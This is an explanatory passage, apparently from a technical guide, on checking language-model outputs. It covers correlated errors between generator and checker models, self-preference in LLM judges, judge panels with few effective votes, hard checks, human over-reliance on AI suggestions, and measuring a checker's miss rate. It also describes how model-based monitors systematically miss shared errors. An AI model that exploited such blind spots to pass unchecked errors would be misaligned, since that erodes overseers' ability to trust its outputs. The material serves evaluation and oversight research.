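A checker that has no source, or has one that may be unreliable, can search for evidence. The judge in *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about audio, can search the web before it judges an answer to a general-knowledge question. For the shop, a search might find the current returns page and show that the 60-day limit is outdated. Checks based on disagreement between samples can't do this because they add no new evidence.

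Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, measured how much outside evidence helps, using a curated medical vocabulary instead of the web. GPT-5.5 judged each option in 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions as true, false or unknown. Whenever it answered "unknown", the system looked up the option's terms and had the model judge all the options for that question again. Accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2% with GPT-5.5 and from 91.1% to 93.4% with DeepSeek-R1. Some of the gain may not come from the evidence, because "unknown" counts as a wrong answer and a guess on the second attempt would sometimes be right. The method also can't correct a confident mistake unless the model answers "unknown" for another option on the same question.

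Checking claims against the open web introduces errors that checking against a fixed source does not. Tang and colleagues count a claim as supported if any one document supports it, so each extra document is another chance for the checker to accept a false claim by mistake. Many web pages also copy from one another, so dozens of them may repeat a popular mistake. The checker will then accept the false claim even if it correctly judges whether each page supports it.

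Pages may also contradict each other, so the system needs a rule for which to believe. For the return limit, the shop's current policy outranks anything a search engine finds. But for whether a shoe's material causes allergies, the shop's own page may be the less reliable source.

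## Why a checker misses the errors its generator makes

Most checkers built from language models were trained on much the same text as the generator. If a mistake is common in that text, the generator may repeat it and the checker may then accept it. The checker's approval may therefore add little evidence, as when one web page repeats a claim copied from another. Two models have correlated errors when they make the same mistakes more often than they would if their errors were independent.

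### Where shared errors come from

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasts by language models, suggests three causes of the errors that models share. The major developers all train on large parts of the public internet, so their models learn the same facts and popular mistakes. Most then train on human feedback, which may give the models similar habits, such as how confident they sound. The models also share a basic design, the transformer.

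The study found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. This is weaker evidence of shared flaws than it looks, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both are measured against the same unpredictable outcomes.

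Some models are also related by descent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the generator in one of Montgomery and colleagues' tests, is an Alibaba Qwen model trained on outputs of DeepSeek's R1, so it may share errors with both companies' models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared two Meta models, a Llama 3.2 model that handles images and the text-only Llama 3.1 model it builds on. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so 99.87% of the time. A developer therefore can't rely on names to tell whether two models are related.

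The generator and checker can also make the same error because they read the same misleading text, such as the online shop's outdated returns page.

Sometimes neither the generator nor the checker has the information it needs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and examined the ones nearly every model got wrong. Two of the ten hardest depended on a resolution that was not in the prompt. Another concerned a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. On two others, the right answer was "both" or "none", but the models tended to choose a more specific option.

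### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

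Models from the same company made the same errors more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Accuracy mattered more than company on HELM, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched other models' errors about 5.5 points more often. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because when the key is wrong, two accurate models that both choose the right option are counted as sharing an error.

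Agreement between accurate models is hard to interpret in general, because they agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 0.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A value of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

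Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the link remained after they accounted for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers by the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

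In a separate comparison of 130 models, more accurate models from different developers were more similar to each other. If this continues, a stronger checker will have more knowledge but will also share more of a strong generator's remaining errors. The evidence is correlational, however, and comes from older models and multiple-choice questions.

### Checking one's own answers, a relative's and a stranger's

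Lu and colleagues tested how the relationship between generator and verifier affects checking. The study covered 37 models and nine benchmarks, though its main results come from 21 models in the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each verifier read a problem and an answer, reasoned in writing, and labelled the answer correct or incorrect. The answers came from the verifier itself, from other models in its family, or from other families.

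Verifier gain, the improvement in accuracy from keeping only the answers a verifier accepts, was smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked other models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

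Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' written solutions were. The more similar the solutions, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers, even when the models came from different families.

One explanation for the small gain from self-checking is that reasoning models already check their work while they answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model's first drafts contain 300 errors and it corrects 180 before it finishes, the remaining 120 are the ones its checking missed, so checking again in the same way will find few of them. If the model didn't check while answering, all 300 would be left for the later check.

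Training seems to contribute as well. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after training for reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems but accepted more of their own wrong answers, while their gains from checking other model families' answers increased.

Checking across families may work better partly because the generators being checked are weaker. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were the strongest families in the study, so most of the answers they checked from other families came from weaker generators, which make more errors and probably more obvious ones. Zhou and colleagues, whom Gupta and Joshi cite, found that a verifier caught a far larger share of errors from weak generators than from strong ones. A cleaner test would compare equally accurate generators from the verifier's own family and from other families.

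### Preference for one's own text

A judge may also favour an answer because it resembles the judge's own writing. Earlier studies measured this by having a model compare its own wrong answer with a better one from another model, and many judges often chose their own. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that the judge had already got these questions wrong, so it may be unable to tell which answer is better. They therefore repeated the comparison with another model's wrong answer in place of the judge's.

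On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% of being the better choice, but it gave other models' wrong answers about 41%, so the first figure isn't evidence of self-preference. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3% and other models' about 29%, so only about 6 points are due to whose answer it was. Gemma 2 9B showed a much stronger preference on open-ended requests, giving its own inferior answers 43.5% and other models' about 21%. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies and controlled for how models judge other models' wrong answers, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

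Models do favour their own outputs when judging, but much of the self-preference that earlier studies measured was poor judgement on hard questions. Switching to an equally weak judge from another company would remove the self-preference, but the new judge would still make mistakes on hard questions.

The remaining self-preference does not seem to be only a preference for familiar wording. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges that grade against a list of criteria, using outputs that were all highly predictable to the judge. It still found clear self-preference on programming tasks (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means none) but barely any on health questions (1.03). On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce the bias by changing the style of the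 responses and the data used in the later stages of training. Rewriting an answer in a neutral style does not correct its factual mistakes.

### What a second checker adds

Correlation determines how many errors a second checker will catch. Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of all bad outputs, and r is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 30% of errors, both miss the same error 9% of the time when their misses are independent, and about 18% of the time when their misses have a correlation of 0.44 (0.09 + 0.44 × 0.21).

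| Correlation | Bad outputs that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 56% |
| 0.44 | 18% | 39% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

The second checker catches 70% of all bad outputs in every row, but at a correlation of 0.44 it catches only 39% of those the first one missed. A developer who tests the two checkers separately would measure a 70% catch rate for each and could easily overestimate how many bad outputs they catch together.

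A similar formula applies to a panel of n judges. If their errors are independent and each has variance σ², the average of their errors has variance σ²/n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would vary equally:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

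The figure of two effective votes comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which used a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses, and on RewardBench the better of two responses.

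| Test | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The majority vote of nine judges was clearly worse than the best single judge on three tests and about equal on the fourth. But a developer needs labelled examples to identify the best judge, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice when there are none.

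On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli calculates that about 0.02% of unanimous answers would be wrong if the judges were independent. When the judges reasoned in writing first, their average correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456 and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Althoubi found that reasoning makes one model's wrong answers coincide more often, and the same may happen between models.

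Many questions in the first three tests are ambiguous, and the answer counted as correct is the one most of 100 human annotators chose, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings of a sentence. But on the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli estimates that ten human labels count as 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The human figure is well below ten because people also make more errors on hard questions.

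### Does mixing model families help?

Choosing judges from different model families only slightly reduced the correlation between them in Kohli's data. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. If two checkers each miss 30% of bad outputs, the lower correlation reduces the share that both miss from 18.2% to 17.2%.

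The three most strongly correlated pairs each matched models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had only 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel had, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions.

This conflicts less with Lu and colleagues' results than it seems to. They found the largest difference between a model checking itself and a model checking one from another family, and a separate judge from any company avoids self-checking, the worst case. Kohli's judges were also all fairly strong, with similar error rates, whereas Lu and colleagues' models differed greatly in ability.

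More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes did not recover much accuracy either. Kohli compared the majority's accuracy with what independent judges of the same quality would achieve. On MNLI, the majority was 72% accurate, while independent judges would have reached 94%. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or estimating their error patterns from the votes alone, closed at most 11% of this gap on any test. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

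The Colombian law benchmark gives a similar result for answers instead of verdicts. A majority vote of all 15 models answered 84.3% of the 305 questions correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone answered 90.5%, or 19 more questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues attribute the gap between that figure and the vote's score to correlated errors. As evidence, they report that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

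The 98.4% is about what random guessing would produce. With four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would pick the right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the figure doesn't show how much a better way of combining the answers could gain. Correlated errors only partly explain why the vote lost to Gemini, since models that were right only 58% of the time also had a full vote. The vote still did about ten points better than the average model, so it is useful to someone who doesn't know which model to trust.

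Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Models were grouped more by ability than by the company that made them. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the measure counted shared correct answers as agreement, so strong models would form a group even if their errors were unrelated.

A developer who wants a second model should therefore test candidates on errors that the first checker missed and choose the one that catches the most, rather than choosing by brand. The choice can make a large difference, since correlations between pairs of judges in Kohli's panel ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Halving the average correlation to 0.20 would raise the effective votes of nine judges from 2.2 to 3.5.

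### The independence of checks that use no model

A checker that uses no model can reject an answer that every model would accept. The shop could store its current return limit in a database, and a short program could compare it with any number of days in a reply. If the reply gives 60 days and the database gives 30, the program rejects the reply, however often 60 appeared in the models' training data. Compilers, unit tests and proof checkers are independent in the same way. They can still make errors, but those errors come from missing test cases or badly written rules, not from what a language model learned.

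In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, Ramesh and Huang (2026) tested how much such checks contribute when a system chooses among several outputs. Their system removes any output that fails a hard check, such as a program that does not run or an answer that cites a nonexistent document. It then ranks the rest by a weighted mix of softer scores, some of them from language models. They tested the system on writing secure code, competitive programming, planning a robot's movements and answering questions from retrieved documents.

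Most of the improvement came from combining the hard checks with a choice among several candidates, which raised the share of safe programs by up to 28 percentage points on the secure-coding task. The gain was close to zero or slightly negative where the first candidate was usually good already. Having a language model select and weight the softer scores for each task added no measurable improvement, because the candidates that passed the hard checks had nearly the same scores.

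Hard checks cover only what someone can state precisely. As Ramesh and Huang note, a compiler can show that a program is well formed but not that it solves the problem. The shop's program can compare numbers of days, but the shop still needs a model or a person to judge whether a reply addresses what the customer asked.

A check can also lose its independence if a model writes it. Suppose a programmer asks for a discount on orders over $100, and the generator writes a program that also gives the discount at exactly $100. If the same model then writes the tests, it may write one that requires the discount at $100, and the wrong program will pass even though no model is involved in running the test. A different model may make different mistakes, but not necessarily fewer. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that LLMs wrote to repair weak test suites wrongly rejected the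 known correct solution. A test is most independent when a person derives the expected results from the specification before seeing the program.

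## Combining checks and measuring what still gets through

Checks run by programs and checks run by language models tend to make different mistakes, so a system can catch more errors by using both. The right combination depends on the output. The last column of the table lists the checks worth using when a mistake would be serious.

| Output | Checks that fit | Error they leave | Verification worth paying for |
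|---|---|---|---|
| Short computed answer | Recalculation by a program, or a vote weighted by a scoring verifier | A wrong answer that most samples share | An independent calculation |
| Code | Compiler and tests, then a critic model | Behaviour that no test covers | Tests that a person derives from the specification |
| Summary of documents | Grounding checker on each claim | Omissions, and mistakes in the documents | A reader who compares the summary with the documents |
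| Open factual answer | Search for sources, then a grounding checker | A mistake that the sources repeat | A look at the original record |
| Advice | Guardrail classifier, then a judge with criteria written by experts | Advice that is sound in general but wrong for this person | A qualified professional |
| Agent action | Fixed limits on amounts and permissions, then a classifier | A permitted action that the user did not want | Human approval before anything irreversible |

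One reply can involve several rows. If the online shop's assistant explains the returns policy and then issues a refund, the explanation needs a grounding checker and the refund needs a limit.

### Exact tests first, then models, then people

If an output has to pass every check, the order of the checks doesn't affect which outputs get through, but it does affect how much money and staff time they take. The shop's program can compare a number of days with the database at almost no cost, a judge costs a little for each reply, and a member of staff needs several minutes. If the program's test runs first, the judge and the staff don't have to check the replies it rejects.

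An exact test also shows why each output failed, which the generator can use to revise it. In one experiment by Ramesh and Huang, the generator received the failed checks for its programs and could revise them once. A combined score for correctness and security rose from 0.75 to 0.85, and the number of tasks without an acceptable program fell from four to one out of 25. The three programs that became acceptable had only lacked a line that loads a library.

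An early check that rejects outputs outright should raise very few false alarms, because no later check can correct them. A first stage that only sends suspicious outputs to a later check, as in Anthropic's staged guardrail, can raise many more.

### Tests that raise no false alarms

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) presents tests that should never reject a correct output. An optimization model describes a decision, such as how to deliver parcels at the lowest cost, in mathematical form so that a program called a solver can find the best plan. LLMs can write these models from a description in words, but a model may run without errors and still describe the wrong problem.

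Suppose a firm can make at most 200 trips. Raising the limit to 400 can't increase its lowest possible cost, because every earlier plan is still allowed. But if the LLM mistakenly wrote "at least 200 trips", raising the number to 400 may force extra trips and increase the cost. That increase proves the LLM's model of the problem is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Other tests check that the cost is zero when every requirement is zero, or that the result stays the same when all the numbers for two interchangeable products are swapped. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model is correct.

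The tests flagged none of 326 correct models. An earlier method flagged 54.9% of them, because it treats a limit as missing if drastically tightening it changes the result by less than 5%. That also happens in a correct model when the firm has plenty of spare capacity.

Li and Hai then planted errors in the correct models. The table shows the share of these errors they detected, first with a human-written formulation to guide the tests and then with only the LLM's model.

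| Planted error | With human formulation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| A limit in the wrong direction | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| A limit or requirement left out | 42.9% | 0% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| The whole objective doubled | 0% | 0% |

Li and Hai proved in advance that their tests could not detect the last error, doubling every cost, which is harmless because it doesn't change which plan is cheapest. An omission can do damage, since the plan may require 300 trips when the firm can make only 200. Without the human formulation, the tests can't detect from the model that a limit is missing. Across all the planted errors, detection fell from 44.5% to 29.2%. Their full system also rejects any model that leaves out a number from the description, which should catch some omissions.

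The guarantee against false alarms also depends on knowing what each number means. When an LLM read the descriptions and labelled the numbers as limits, costs and so on, the tests flagged 155 of the 562 models whose answers matched the key. A review found that 119 of these flags came from wrong labels. The other 36 models were faulty, though their answers happened to be right.

Li and Hai also compared the tests with an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, taking the majority of its five verdicts. The test set had 108 faulty models, excluding harmless changes, and 60 correct ones.

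| Check | Faulty models flagged | Correct models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 63 | 0 |
| Judge | 105 | 7 |
| Either | 106 | 7 |

The tests caught only one faulty model that the judge missed, so they are mainly useful for separating proven faults from the judge's opinions. A developer can automatically return the 63 models that failed a test for correction, with the failed test attached, and have a person review the 50 that only the judge flagged, of which 43 are faulty. The errors in these models were planted. The judge raised more false alarms on models that an LLM had actually written, flagging 96.5% of those with wrong answers but also 35.6% of those with right ones.

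### Weighting many weak verifiers

In Ramesh and Huang's system, choosing the weights for each task added nothing. On competitive-programming problems, the weighted mix of softer scores did slightly worse than choosing programs only by the share of available tests they passed. With one generator, the first program passed 48.1% of the hidden tests on average. Choosing by the weighted mix raised this to 65.6%, and choosing only by available tests raised it to 67.6%. A softer score can also favor a worse option. In an early robot experiment, smoother movements looked better but were less safe because they gave the controller less time to settle.

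Weights matter more when the verifiers differ greatly in quality. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and LLM judges. It turns their scores into accept or reject votes, discards the least useful verifiers, and estimates how accurate the others are, mostly without labelled answers.

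The estimate relies on how often verifiers agree. If two verifiers' errors are independent, then

P(both accept) − P(first accepts) × P(second accepts) = p(1 − p)(t₁ − f₁)(t₂ − f₂)

where p is the share of answers that are correct, and t and f are the shares of correct and wrong answers that each verifier accepts. The left side needs no labels, and Weaver estimates p from a labelled 1% of the questions. Suppose p is 0.5 and the left side is 0.12 for verifiers A and B, 0.04 for A and C, and 0.03 for B and C. If all three are better than chance, t − f must be 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. Each verifier's overall acceptance rate then gives its t and f separately.

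Weaver combines the verifiers' votes using the odds calculation for checkers. If a verifier accepts a fraction t of correct answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, and its rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). If verifier A has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, its acceptance multiplies the odds by 9. If two weak verifiers with t = 0.6 and f = 0.4 reject the same answer, each rejection multiplies the odds by two thirds. Together, the three votes turn even odds into 4 to 1 in favour of the answer, although two of the three verifiers rejected it.

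The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, with up to 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain vote | 72.2% |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

Weaver's lead of 18.6 points over the unweighted average came partly from its weights and partly from having more verifiers. When both used the same verifiers, Weaver's lead was between 2.4 and 10.1 points.

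The method's main weakness is that it assumes verifiers make independent errors. Verifiers that share mistakes also agree often, so the method can overestimate their accuracy and give them too much weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute to correlated errors. Weaver also had trouble on a set of very hard competition problems, where few of the answers were correct.

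Running dozens of verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. On GPQA Diamond, it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and added 0.57% to the compute needed to generate the answers. They trained it on questions from the same benchmark, so a developer with different questions would probably need to train another.

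### Requiring every check or only one

A system that runs more than one check needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose two checkers each accept 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs, 700 of them correct.

| Rule | Correct released | Wrong released | Correct blocked | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
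| Use one checker | 630 | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Release if both accept | 567 | 27 | 133 | 0 |
| Release if either accepts | 693 | 153 | 7 | 0 |
| Send disagreements to a person | 567 | 27 | 7 | 252 |

Requiring both checkers to accept an output cuts the number of wrong outputs released from 90 to 27 but nearly doubles the number of correct outputs blocked. Requiring only one to accept releases more wrong outputs but blocks fewer correct ones. If the checkers tend to make the same errors, adding the second changes both numbers less.

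When two checks look for different faults, an output should have to pass both. A reply that the returns page supports can still reveal another customer's address, so it needs the guardrail check as well as the grounding check. Accepting an output that passes either check makes sense when each checker rarely accepts wrong answers but often rejects correct ones in an unfamiliar form. TinyV, for example, recovered correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected.

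### Unresolved outputs and human review

The last row of the table adds a third outcome, "unresolved", for outputs on which the checkers disagree. Of the 252 unresolved outputs, 126 are correct and 126 are wrong, so the system should neither release nor block them all. If a person judged every one correctly, the system would release 693 correct outputs and still only 27 wrong ones. An output can also be unresolved because the source is missing or no candidate passes the hard checks. If nobody can review an unresolved output, the system should withhold it and tell the user that it could not confirm an answer.

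Withholding outputs can make a system look safer than it is. Ramesh and Huang counted every task without an acceptable program as perfectly safe. Their largest improvement was from 66% to 94% safe, but four of the 25 tasks had no program. Without those four tasks, the final figure was still about 93%, but developers should always report how many outputs the system withheld.

Human review helps only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the checker. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were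 wrong. A real system might have a different error rate, so these figures may not apply elsewhere.

In a randomised experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction required extra work. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), after briefly using an AI system for literature reviews, 22 of 63 people expressed high trust in its summaries without further checking.

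Users who are often asked for approval can start giving it out of habit. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A classifier now makes most of these decisions by default on several plans, and Anthropic says it did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested. If the classifier keeps blocking the agent's actions, the agent asks the user, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The classifier can still allow risky commands, so Anthropic recommends running the agent in an isolated environment, which limits the damage from mistakes that both the classifier and the user miss.

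It may help to hide the checker's verdict until the reviewer has reached their own. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on AI recommendations when they had to decide before seeing them. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. The shop should therefore show its staff the relevant sentence of the returns policy next to the reply, without a label such as "approved". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that having a human approval step doesn't show how carefully people review or how many faults they miss. The shop can also mix in a few replies with known mistakes to measure how many the staff catch.

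### Measuring a checker on real traffic

A developer who looks only at rejected outputs can find false alarms but not the errors that the checker missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that checked agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. With such a judge, a flag rate near zero doesn't show that errors are rare.

The developer should label random samples of both accepted and rejected outputs. Suppose the shop's checker accepts 7,200 of 10,000 replies, and staff label 200 replies from each group without seeing the verdicts.

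| Group | Replies | Correct in sample of 200 | Estimated correct | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 7,200 | 175 | 6,300 | 900 |
| Rejected | 2,800 | 50 | 700 | 2,100 |

The checker therefore accepts 6,300 of 7,000 correct replies, so t = 0.9, and 900 of 3,000 wrong ones, so f = 0.3. The shop has to scale the samples up before calculating these rates because it sampled rejected replies more heavily. In the raw samples, the checker accepted 175 of 225 correct replies, which would put t too low, at 0.78.

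With t and f known, the shop can estimate the quality of later replies from the pass rate alone. If a share θ of replies is correct, then

pass rate = θt + (1 − θ)f

and therefore

θ = (pass rate − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a checker passes 90% of correct replies and 30% of incorrect ones. A pass rate of 0.72 then gives (0.72 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.70, so about 70% of the replies are correct. The pass rate is only slightly too high here, but a pass rate of 0.48 would mean that only 30% were correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a checker with these error rates overstates quality when fewer than 75% of outputs are correct and understates it when more are. The checker also makes improvements look smaller, since a rise from 50% to 70% correct increases the pass rate only from 60% to 72%.

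The result is uncertain because t and f come from samples. If the number of unlabelled outputs is very large, the standard error is about

√(θ²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀) / (t − f)

where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong outputs in the labelled sample. A random sample of 200 replies would include about 140 correct and 60 wrong ones, which gives a 95% margin of about 8 points either way. Simply counting the correct replies in the same sample gives a smaller margin of about 6 points. With a better checker, at t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the correction would have a margin of only about 3 points. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven LLM judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot replies was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone.

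The correction can still save work with a weaker checker, because the shop can reuse t and f for later batches, even if the share of correct replies changes, as long as the checker's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when t − f is small, since dividing by it magnifies any error in the measured rates.

Estimating how often a rare event occurs requires an especially good estimate of f. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly reported a match for 61 of the 70 matching pairs and wrongly reported one for 3 of the other 94, so t = 0.871 and f = 0.032. If it reported matches for 5% of a large set of pairs, the corrected estimate of the true match rate would be about 2%.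 One more false match among the 94 pairs would lower that estimate to about 1%.

### How many outputs to audit, and when to repeat it

Errors can still get through when an audit finds none. If 1% of accepted outputs were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Finding no errors in 300 outputs is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 1%, or 72 wrong replies among the 7,200 that the shop's checker accepts. When an audit finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of outputs audited, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs. For payments and other costly actions, it may be cheaper to verify every case above a certain amount.

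Developers need to repeat the measurement when they change the generator. For one verifier that Gupta and Joshi discuss, f rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the generators got stronger. The pass rate would be about 88% if t = 0.9 and a strong generator is right 70% of the time. A developer who still uses f = 0.32 would calculate from that pass rate that 96% of the answers are correct, which is 26 points too high.

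New users can also change the checker's error rates, because they may ask harder questions or write in another language. The correction accounts for a larger share of wrong answers, but not for a checker that rejects more correct answers, as the same verifier did on hard problems. The developer therefore needs fresh labels from the new users' traffic.

A new version of the checker is easier to test, because the developer can run it on outputs that people have already labelled. A version counts as new if the developer changes the judge's prompt or threshold, or if the provider updates the model behind it. The old labels are useful only while the correct answers stay the same. If a shop cuts its return limit from 60 days to 30, for example, staff have to relabel every stored reply that mentions the limit.
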